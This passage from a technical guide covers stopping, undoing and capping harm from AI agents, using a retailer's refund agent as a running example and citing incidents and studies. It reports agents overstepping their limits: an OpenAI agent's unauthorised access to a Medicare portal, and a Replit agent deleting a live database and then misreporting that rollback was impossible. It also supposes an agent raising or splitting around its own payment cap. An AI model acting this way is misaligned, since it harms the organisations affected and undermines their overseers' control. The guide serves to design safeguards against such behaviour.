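| Web browsing | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 37.6 seconds |

The refund agent pays one refund every 43 seconds on average, so a system this fast could deal with one wrong refund before the next went out. But it would help only with visible mistakes, such as paying £400 instead of £40, not with a false claim about a broken kettle.

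The times also leave out most of what makes real faults slow to stop. Xiao and colleagues start timing when an action triggers a rule, and they wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in their own test tasks. A fault that no rule covers would never be timed. Even with suitable rules, the system missed three of the 47 incidents that the browsing agent caused, and missed incidents have no detection time to include in the average. The times include no delay for approval either, because no manager had to approve the response.

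For these reasons, the gap between AIR's times, measured in seconds, and ACFE's, measured in months, does not show that agents are easier to correct than people. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with those for security breaches, which often run from days to months. Their results do suggest that software can make detection delay very short when the fault is known and its result is visible. However, the checks made the household and browsing agents take at least 40% longer on safe tasks.

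### When the fault crosses between organisations

A fault can also harm an organisation that does not run the agent. Someone then has to work out whose agent it was and tell those affected. Two 2026 cases involving OpenAI show how long this can take.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the first case describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. The attack lasted about two days, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

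The second case took much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline in Australian time, based on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous event |
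|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 5 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the detection to 11 August, which may reflect the time difference. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox for reports from the public, and the agency's security staff saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the incident until 19 September.

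The harm in this case did not build up daily as wrong refunds do. OpenAI told the agency it had found no sign of lasting access. But the weakness remained for 88 days, during which someone else could have used it.

Detection took most of the 88 days, but the 29 days before the email are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information.

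Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, though Infobae does not make clear whether the 48 hours were counted from the access or from its detection.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A reporting deadline could shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and reporting it, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, unless it had also given companies a reason to look harder.

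### Why records understate the delay

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it reviewed its models' activity. The review was extensive and began after the attack on Hugging Face and other platforms in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian systems had not detected the access in June, and Kwon agreed at the October hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. A list of OpenAI's known incidents at the end of July would have left out the Medicare access, so the average detection delay on that list would have looked shorter.

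Every record of faults omits those nobody has found yet, which can make the average detection delay look shorter than it is. Suppose a large company's faults started evenly over the past 30 days, and the true mean detection delay is 60 days. A fault that began ten days ago is in the record only if somebody found it within ten days. No recorded delay can exceed 30 days, which is half the true mean.

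Suppose also that detection delays are exponential, so an undetected fault has the same chance of coming to light each day. If W is the number of days that the record covers and m is the true mean detection delay, then:

share found = 1 − (m/W)(1 − e^(−W/m))

With W = 30 and m = 60, the share is 1 − 2(1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 21%. Of every 100 faults, the company has found 21, with a mean detection delay of about nine days. Its managers might conclude that they typically find faults in just over a week, even though the other 79 are still undetected.

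A short record also contains very little information about long delays. If the true mean were 600 days instead of 60, the company would have found only 2.5% of its faults, but their mean delay would still be about ten days. The company therefore could not tell from the recorded delays whether its detection process was slow or almost useless. The number of faults found would not be enough to tell either, because a low number could also mean that few faults had occurred.

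Waiting longer reduces the error. The table assumes a true mean of 60 days throughout.

| Period over which faults started | Share found so far | Mean delay of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Past 30 days | 21% | 9 days |
| Past 90 days | 48% | 23 days |
| Past year | 84% | 48 days |

The company could therefore leave recent faults out of its average. If it counted only those that began at least six months ago, it would have found at least 95% of them, and their mean delay would be at least 51 days. But this average would describe how well the company detected faults half a year ago, and it may have changed its software or staff since.

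Grouping faults by when they were discovered, as ACFE does, avoids some of this bias. Its survey covers investigations from a fixed period, however long ago the fraud began, so a five-year fraud can appear. But it includes only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. It also omits frauds that nobody finds, just as any organisation's incident log omits harms that reviewers see but do not recognise.

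Planted faults avoid the problem because the organisation knows about all of them, including those its staff miss. Suppose the retailer plants 20 wrong refunds and its staff find 12 within 30 days, after an average of eight days. Reporting eight days as the detection delay would repeat the mistake. The retailer should report that staff found 60% within 30 days and that the other eight refunds went undetected for at least 30 days. Even if staff found those eight on day 31, the average for all 20 would be about 17 days.

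## Testing what can be undone, and by when

Some wrong refunds have already gone out by the time the retailer stops a fault. How much of the damage the retailer can repair depends on what the agent did and how long ago.

Exact restoration puts everything back as it was, for example when an engineer retrieves the previous version of a file that nobody else has opened. Compensation makes up for a harm without erasing it. A shop that charged a customer twice can refund the extra charge, but it can't undo the week the customer spent overdrawn. A harm that neither can repair is a permanent loss. If a stranger has read a customer's medical history, nothing can make the stranger forget it. A button marked "undo" may lead to any of these outcomes, so an organisation has to test what the button does.

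### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November 2026, propose a set of "Reversibility Classes" for the actions of AI agents. They hold that exact restoration is possible only if:

- somebody recorded the prior state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action;
- the person or agent doing the repair already has the authority to put that state back without anyone else's help; and
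- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund usually fails this test. The retailer's log records what the agent paid, but the retailer cannot take £40 back out of a customer's bank account on its own, and the customer may already have spent it. The retailer can only hope for compensation. But an edit to its internal stock list could pass.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for how freely an agent may act in each. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the retailer.

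| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Looking up an order |
| R1: Restorable | Meets all the requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2: Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Paying a refund that the bank can recall for a small fee |
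| R3: Hard to recover | Repair needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Removing a clerk's access to the payment system |
| R4: Irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act alone | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

The scheme therefore allows after-the-fact review for R1 actions, and for R2 actions within a budget. It assigns unrecognised actions to R4. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is also R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. The classes do not measure severity. A newsletter sent to the wrong list is irreversible but may hardly matter, while a compensable payment could bankrupt the retailer before the money comes back.

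Waghmare and Sufi published draft classes for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put the 333 tools that change nothing in R0. Of the other 203, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. The share in R4 is much higher than Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the registry counts each tool once however often agents use it and normally classes a tool by the broadest effect it can have.

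The only review of these labels gives little reason to trust them. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI model had proposed, and only 75 ratings matched the registry. Of the 73 that differed, 67 put the tool in a higher class. The review covered all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1) and kept only one of them in that class. Part of the disagreement arises because the scheme doesn't settle whether an incidental notification counts as an outsider seeing the change. Still, it's worrying that the R1 labels held up worst, because that class lets an agent act first and report later.

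There is also no evidence yet that using the classes reduces harm. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a system based on the classes would have paused for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It would have paused before all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But the whole improvement came from counting web page fetches as a possible way for data to leak, and a replay cannot show what users would have done when asked.

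### When restoring the old state destroys later work

The preprint's recovery experiments are more informative than its labels. In one, an agent edited a text file, and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, and each way gave the same result for all four versions of the file.

| What the colleague did | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
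|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so a test that only compared the file with its earlier state would have counted every attempt as a success. Likewise, when an agent created a database table and someone else added a row, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also deleted the new row. In a version-control system, an undo command removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place.

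These were small tests on invented files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur. They do show that an action can stop being safe to undo without any outsider seeing it. If the refund agent corrupts the stock list on Monday, restoring Sunday's copy an hour later loses almost no data. Restoring it on Friday would erase the records of that week's deliveries. The retailer should therefore test recovery on a system that people have kept using, and check that their work survives.

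### Undo, compensation and effects already released

The proposal to let AI agents act first and undo later goes back to GOEX, a paper by Patil and colleagues that described a program for running agents' actions. The program combined an undo function with "damage confinement", which limited the worst that could happen when undo was unavailable. A user might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address, for instance, but not give it access to a bank account. The program confined damage mainly by withholding passwords, so an agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, would get access to Slack but not to the bank.

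GOEX offered two ways to undo a database change. It could make the change immediately and reverse it later with a second operation, or it could leave the change provisional until the user confirmed it. A provisional change is more certain to be reversible, but it slows the system down and amounts to prior approval of the final step. Undoing an immediate change requires the right reverse operation. If developers had not supplied one, GOEX had a language model write it and recorded whether it worked, on the principle that the model could be "wrong at most once". One failed reversal may be tolerable for a chat message, but it could be ruinous for a large payment. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how often its undo succeeded.

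The second operation is a compensating transaction. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky agent actions, traces its use in agents to the "Saga" pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that counteracts it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the counteracting steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a shop would cancel a delivery before returning the goods to its stock list.

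Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the email. Saving a checkpoint of the whole system beforehand would not help, because the checkpoint would contain only what the system controls, which does not include the recipient's inbox. *ACRFence* (2026), which deals with attacks that exploit restored agents, calls this a case of the long-known "output commit problem". The usual solution is to hold back anything sent outside the system until a rollback is no longer expected.

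Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on jobs that the system had to abandon after preparing an outgoing message. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Hold the message until the job is complete (Atomix) | 0 |
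| Atomix, with the message put in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method still delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out. Holding messages works well here, but only if somebody has correctly identified which actions are irreversible. It also catches only jobs that the system detects as failed. Atomix does not check whether a message is right, so it would release a refund for a false claim about a broken kettle once the paperwork was complete.

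Compensation also has to satisfy the people who suffered the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. However, when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A retailer's compensation scheme that pleases one customer may therefore not please another.

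### How well agents repair their own mistakes

Software for undoing agents' actions has improved considerably since GOEX. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and running programs, and records how to reverse each change the agent makes to a remote database. Before the agent deletes or alters a row, Planarian copies the old values so it can restore them. It refuses any remote action that it cannot work out how to reverse. The system added only 1–3% to the time agents took on administrative tasks.

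Planarian's guarantee holds only if nobody else changes the data the agent is using. This is realistic for an agent with its own database, but a retailer's staff and customers change its records all day, so a rollback could erase their work, as in the file experiments.

An agent can also repeat the same mistake after a rollback. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, and that 56 failed because of a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model did the analysis, and a sample of failures cannot show how often recovery works. But the problem is plausible enough that newer systems such as Planarian and *AgentRewind* (2026) try to address it by giving a restored agent information about its earlier attempts.

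*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether agents can repair mistakes without such software, which is harder. It collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks, then had 12 models continue from just after each one. To complete a recovery, the agent had to correct the error, protect other data and finish the original task. On tasks involving a user, it also had to admit the mistake. The best model completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan.

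These figures are low partly because some of the errors can't be fixed. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 and proved that 15 were impossible to fix, leaving 57 unknown. When given a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol fixed 13 of 18 fixable errors in telecom and banking tasks, so a strong model may do quite well if someone has already worked out what went wrong. A bigger concern for the retailer is that agents could finish a task without noticing the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and some of those left a duplicate payment.

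Attempts at recovery can also cause duplicate payments. Suppose the bank pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated lost confirmations across several kinds of software. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials. The main study used small open models, though commercial models also showed a gap between doing tasks and recovering from faults. On *UndoBench*'s two payment tasks, duplicates disappeared when each request carried a unique key that let the payment service recognise a repeat. The retailer's agent should use such keys both when paying refunds and when recalling them.

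An agent's account of what it can repair may also be wrong. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database in 2025 and told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly concludes that repair should rely on backups, logs and people outside the agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) similarly uses a transaction log to work out what to reverse, instead of asking the model to reconstruct it.

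### The race against the undo deadline

Even a reliable repair has to happen in time. In the five-day fault, the payment provider allowed recalls for three days, so the retailer knew exactly which refunds it could still recover. The deadline often varies. If the retailer also paid some refunds as store credit, it could cancel the credit only until the customer spent it, which might be within an hour or after several months.

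Correction and spending are then in a race. Let m be the mean time until the retailer cancels a wrong credit, and u the mean time until the customer spends it. If both times follow exponential distributions and are independent, correction happens at a rate of 1/m per day and spending at a rate of 1/u. The chance that spending comes first is its share of the combined rate:

share corrected too late = (1/u) / (1/m + 1/u) = m / (m + u)

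If the retailer takes two days on average and customers take ten, the share is 2/12, or one in six, even though the retailer is five times as fast. The next table shows where the risk comes from.

| Time until correction | Time until the customer spends the credit | Corrected too late |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 days | Always 10 days | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 2 days | Always 10 days | 0.7% |
| Always 2 days | Exponential, mean 10 days | 18% |
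| Exponential, mean 2 days | Exponential, mean 10 days | 17% |

Nearly all of the risk comes from customers who spend quickly. If every correction takes exactly two days, the result is slightly worse, because the retailer loses the very fast corrections that sometimes happen before an early spender uses the credit. An average deadline is a poor guide to safety, so the retailer needs to know how many credits customers spend in the first day or two.

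The correction time in this calculation also runs until the retailer cancels the individual credit, which may be well after it switches off the agent. If finding the affected credits takes another day on average, nearly one in four corrections comes too late.

The retailer can reduce the risk by speeding up correction or by moving the deadline. Halving the correction time to one day brings the share down to 9%, and so does doubling the average time customers take to spend. But suppose the retailer instead makes new credit unavailable for the first three days. If this hold has length h, and the usual spending pattern begins only when it ends, then:

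share corrected too late = e^(−h/m) × m / (m + u)

With h = 3, the share is 3.7%. The hold lengthens the average deadline only from ten days to 13. It still lowers the share more than lengthening the average to 20 days would, because it removes the early deadlines, which cause most of the losses.

A hold can also change what kind of repair is possible. Before a payment leaves the retailer, cancelling it may restore the original state exactly, because the retailer still controls the money. After release, the retailer has to seek compensation. Soft deletion does the same for data. The system hides a deleted record from users but doesn't erase it for, say, 30 days, and an engineer can restore it until then.

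With a challenge period, the organisation relies on other people to look for mistakes. Some blockchain networks delay withdrawals by about a week so that anyone can dispute a false claim. A challenge period is useful when outsiders can spot an error more easily than the organisation can. It would help little with mistaken refunds, since a customer who receives £40 by accident has no reason to object.

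A hold falls between prior approval and after-the-fact review. Reviewers can stop a payment before it takes effect, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. The formula assumes that reviewers find faults at the usual rate during the hold. If the retailer normally discovers faults only after the money has gone out, for example from its bank statement, a three-day hold merely delays both the payment and the discovery. It also delays refunds to honest customers. At 2,000 refunds a day, holding every refund for three days would keep about 6,000 people waiting at any time.

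### Finding the refunds to recover

Checking all 10,000 refunds from the five-day fault would cost more than the retailer could recover, so it has to narrow the look-back. It can leave out the refunds from the first two days, whose recall window has closed. This leaves 6,000 refunds from the last three days, including 60 wrong ones caused by the fault. Now suppose the agent's records show which version of its instructions produced each refund, and engineers establish that the faulty update affected only kitchen appliances. That leaves 800 refunds. A clerk can check them in about 13 hours, which costs £200. If the bank charges a total of £40 for the recalls, the retailer spends £240 to recover £2,400, or 10p per pound. Its loss after repair is:

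£4,000 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = £1,840

This is £240 less than the £2,080 it would lose if recovery cost 20p per pound. But the saving depends on the look-back finding all 60 refunds. If the fault also affected garden tools, and they accounted for half of the wrong refunds, the same look-back would recover only £1,200. The retailer would still spend £200 on checking and £20 on recalls, so its loss would be £3,020.

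Delay also costs money, because each day before the retailer starts the look-back puts another £800 of wrong refunds beyond recall. Starting a day late would raise the loss from £1,840 to £2,560, even though the agent is no longer paying anyone wrongly. The clerk should start with the oldest refunds that the bank can still recall, because some of them would become unrecoverable if the clerk worked backwards from the newest.

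A narrow search is possible only if the retailer kept the right records beforehand. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves false, the organisation can list the effects that depended on it. Patil and colleagues similarly suggested giving each agent transaction an identifier. Neither practice seems common. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

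The retailer can test its look-back with the planted refunds it uses to measure detection. It could tell a clerk that a particular update was faulty, then see how many planted refunds the search finds and how long the clerk takes to recall them. It should also count the honest customers whose refunds the clerk recalls by mistake, because the repair itself harms them.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

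On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. By the company's account, it released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed.

The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many of those that had received it crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand, and computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike knew how to restore the computers but could no longer reach them, so it had to depend on its customers' staff.

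The 78 minutes therefore tell us little about the total damage. If a computer crashed at 04:09 and stayed out of action for two days, more than 97% of its downtime came after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update. For harms that continue until somebody repairs each affected item, a better estimate than D = rT is:

damage = number of items affected × harm per item per day × mean days until repair

Fast withdrawal still limits the number of items affected, but after that the damage depends on how quickly people can repair them. Suppose a company has 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians who can each repair four an hour. The repairs would take 62.5 hours, or almost eight working days. Hiring more technicians or finding a repair that staff could safely perform themselves would help much more than shortening the original 78 minutes.

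Some of the harm could not be undone by then. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It could refund passengers but could not get them to a wedding they had already missed.

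## Limiting what one action or one fault can do

The retailer will not get all the money back, however well it repairs its mistakes, so it also needs harm caps. These are enforced limits on the harm that one action, or all the actions in a period together, can do.

A low average harm per action is not enough to justify relying on after-the-fact review. The retailer saves about £500 a day, or £182,500 a year, by not paying clerks to check every refund in advance. Suppose the agent once copies an order number into the amount field and refunds a customer £218,450. That is more than a year's savings, and the money leaves before any reviewer can see the mistake. If the agent makes this error once in a million refunds, there is a 90% chance that its last 100,000 refunds contain no example, so its record would look excellent.

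The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, describes a human mistake of this kind. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million entered an order for $444 billion. Orders worth $196 billion reached the bank's electronic trading system, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm, one because its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. Despite the short correction delay, the error cost the bank $48 million, according to Fortune (2024).

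### Size, number and total value

The simplest cap limits the size of a single action. If the payment service rejects any refund above £200, the £218,450 mistake cannot happen. But the limit has to be low enough to stop serious mistakes. Citigroup's system blocked orders above $2 billion in any one stock, a threshold the bank later cut to $250 million. The system had no block on an order's total value, although the equivalent desk in New York had one.

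A task's budget is often a good guide to where to set the cap. In February 2026 Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, ran a promotion with prizes of up to 50,000 won for 695 people. It paid in bitcoin instead of won and gave away about 620,000 bitcoin, according to Financial News (2026). The promotion should have cost at most 35 million won, and one bitcoin was worth about 98 million won, so a cap set at the promotion's budget would have blocked a payment of even one bitcoin. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) describes the Korean regulator's response. Exchanges must automatically block payouts that do not match the planned unit and quantity, and must require higher levels of approval for larger sums.

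A limit on the size of each refund does not limit how many the agent pays. At £200 each, the agent's usual 2,000 refunds could cost £400,000 a day if every one went wrong, and a fault might also make the agent pay more often. The retailer can also limit the number of refunds and their total value.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can pay wrongly in a day | Over five days |
|---|---|---|
| £200 per refund | £400,000 at the usual number of refunds | £2 million |
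| £200 per refund, 3,000 refunds a day | £600,000 at any number the agent attempts | £3 million |
| Both, and £100,000 a day in total | £100,000 | £500,000 |

The limit on total value makes the limit on number almost redundant for refunds. The limit on number matters more when the harm is not financial, for example if the agent also sends emails.

### The most an episode can cost

If an organisation caps the harm at C in any period of length P, and always stops a fault within time T, the most an episode can cost is:

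maximum D = C × (T ÷ P, rounded up)

With a cap of £100,000 in any 24 hours and a correction delay of five days, a fault can cost at most £500,000. If the cap resets at midnight instead, the maximum is £600,000, because a fault that runs from Monday noon to Saturday noon touches six calendar days. The calculation has to use the longest delay the retailer expects, not the average.

The expected loss of £4,000 from a five-day fault doesn't show whether the retailer could afford to lose £500,000. The estimate assumes the fault spoils 1% of refunds, whereas the £500,000 maximum holds for any fault, including one nobody has imagined. The retailer with £50,000 in the bank could not afford even the first day's maximum loss. It could cut the cap to £10,000 a day, but this would block seven-eighths of its normal refunds.

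Capping payouts over a shorter period helps more. The agent pays out about £3,300 in an average hour, so a cap of £10,000 an hour would leave room for busy times. A fault could then cost at most £50,000 if the retailer stopped it within five hours. That is a demanding target for a company that took 54 hours last time, and a £50,000 loss would still use up all its cash.

Caps do little about ordinary faults. The fault that spoils 1% of refunds leaves the daily total at about £80,000, well below the £100,000 limit, so the retailer still has to find it through review. Caps can also delay refunds to honest customers. If returns double after Christmas, the agent will reach its limit around mid-afternoon, and the remaining customers will have to wait. Staff may then raise the limit for the season and forget to lower it again.

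A limit on how much the agent can pay out doesn't prevent harms that involve no payment. If the agent can read every customer's address, it can send one to the wrong person. The retailer can prevent this only by restricting the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it see one order at a time and blocking it from contacting third parties. Permissions can also make wrong payments less damaging. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, and can't total more than the customer paid, a thief has much less to gain from tricking the agent.

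### Releasing a change to a few customers first

Many faults arrive with an update, so an organisation can also limit how many people an update reaches at first. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains how the company's engineers give a new version to a small group, called the canary, and compare it with the rest, called the control. In the chapter's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of traffic, it causes an overall error rate of 1%.

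If the retailer gave its faulty update to 5% of customers, the update would spoil one refund a day instead of twenty, and a five-day fault would cost £200 instead of £4,000. This assumes, as the chapter does, that the retailer would find the fault just as quickly. Suppose instead that a clerk notices a problem only after 50 bad refunds have reached the help desk. That would take two and a half days at full release and 50 days at 5%, and the damage would be £2,000 in both cases.

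How much a canary limits harm therefore depends on measuring its errors separately. Google points out that an overall error rate of 1% may be indistinguishable from other errors, while a 20% rate in the canary group is easy to see next to a control group with very few errors.

The trial also has to last long enough. With the fault, 1.1% of refunds are wrong, so there is a 33% chance that the canary's first 100 refunds contain no mistakes. Over three days and 300 refunds, the retailer would expect about three mistakes with the fault and 0.3 without it. A clerk would need five hours to check all 300. If the retailer then withdrew any update with two or more mistakes, it would catch this fault about 84% of the time, but it would also withdraw about 4% of good updates.

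Some faults will not appear in any small trial. Google warns that performance problems typically show only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet time would probably miss them. A trial should also last at least as long as one complete job. If the retailer inspects returned goods two weeks after refunding them, a three-day trial will end before anyone discovers that the agent is refunding people who send back empty boxes. The two groups may also share equipment or data, such as a stock list. If the new version damages that list, both groups will get worse and the comparison may show no difference. The chapter therefore recommends checking results against absolute standards as well as comparing the groups.

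Other faults appear only after the trial ends. In an incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google says it released new code region by region before its outage of 12 June 2025. The faulty part never ran during the release because only a particular policy change could trigger it. When that change came, it contained blank fields, spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software everywhere. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's view that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have caught the problem before it reached customers.

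An organisation therefore needs to release changes to settings and data in stages, as it would changes to code. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 after configuration changes reached its whole network almost at once. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026), the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected about 28% of applications for 25 minutes. Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually. For one service, it starts with customers on the free plan, which limits the commercial damage but may miss faults in features that only paying customers use. The retailer should treat a new refund policy, or a reworded instruction to the agent, as an update and release it in stages too.

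### Stopping without waiting for a person

An automatic stop halts the system when a measurement crosses a threshold, which removes most of the response delay. Cloudflare's new process, for example, monitors each change as it spreads and reverses it automatically if problems appear.

The Financial Services Commission found that three of the five large Korean exchanges compared their records with their actual coin holdings only once every 24 hours. It now requires a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt to transactions after a large mismatch. These measures could stop people from selling coins they received by mistake, but a single huge payout would happen before the next comparison, so the exchanges still need a cap on payouts.

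If the retailer's agent shuts down whenever its refunds reach £10,000 in an hour or £100,000 in a day, a runaway fault will cost about £10,000 instead of £500,000. The maximum loss hardly changes, however, because a fault that paid out £99,000 a day, spread evenly, would trigger neither stop and could cost £495,000 in five days. To catch more of these slower faults, the retailer could add a threshold based on something other than volume, such as refunds on orders with no record of a returned parcel.

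The organisation also has to decide what happens after a stop. When Cloudflare's system can't read a new configuration, it keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it may let traffic through with reduced functionality, because blocking customers' websites would be worse. The refund agent should instead hold payments in a queue, since a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

### How limits fail

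A system can stay within a limit on each action by splitting a large action into small ones. If the agent decides that a customer is owed £1,000 and the payment service rejects the refund, it might pay £200 five times.

People do this too. In 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy about 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff split the order in two, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The first part bought two million shares with no limit on price, before staff noticed that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The bank's own review concluded that its software should have been able to split such trades automatically. Automatic splitting may well be sensible for trading, but it means the exchange's limit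 does not restrict the total. The retailer needs limits per order and per customer as well as per refund.

Separate caps add up when many copies of a system share a fault. If the retailer runs twenty copies of its agent, each with a cap of £100,000 a day, together they can lose £2 million a day. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance of all twenty failing together is practically zero. If the faults come from a shared update, the chance is 1%. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so looking only at the average would again miss this danger. A single cap on the account from which all the copies pay would limit their combined loss.

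Using different AI models for different copies helps less than one might expect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement could be chance if the questions had few possible answers. The report also describes an experiment in which four agents, from more than one company, spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented.

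A limit is also of little use if the system can change or ignore it. Citigroup's $444 billion order produced 711 warnings. The trader could not override 65 of them but could dismiss the other 646 without reading them all, because the pop-up displayed only 18 at a time. An agent that can edit its own settings might raise the £200 limit to finish a £350 refund. The retailer should therefore set the limit in the payment service and should not give the agent a password that can change it.

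### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault that reasonably simple limits could have contained. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

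Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked those shares and did not test the code again.

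The fault did not show during the staged installation because orders with that setting did not arrive until 1 August, when a new trading programme began. The eighth server then kept sending orders for customers whose trades were already complete. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

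Several controls were missing or did not work:

| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparing orders sent with orders received | None for SMARS |
| Limit on price | A limit that did not cover orders received before the market opened, including the 212 |
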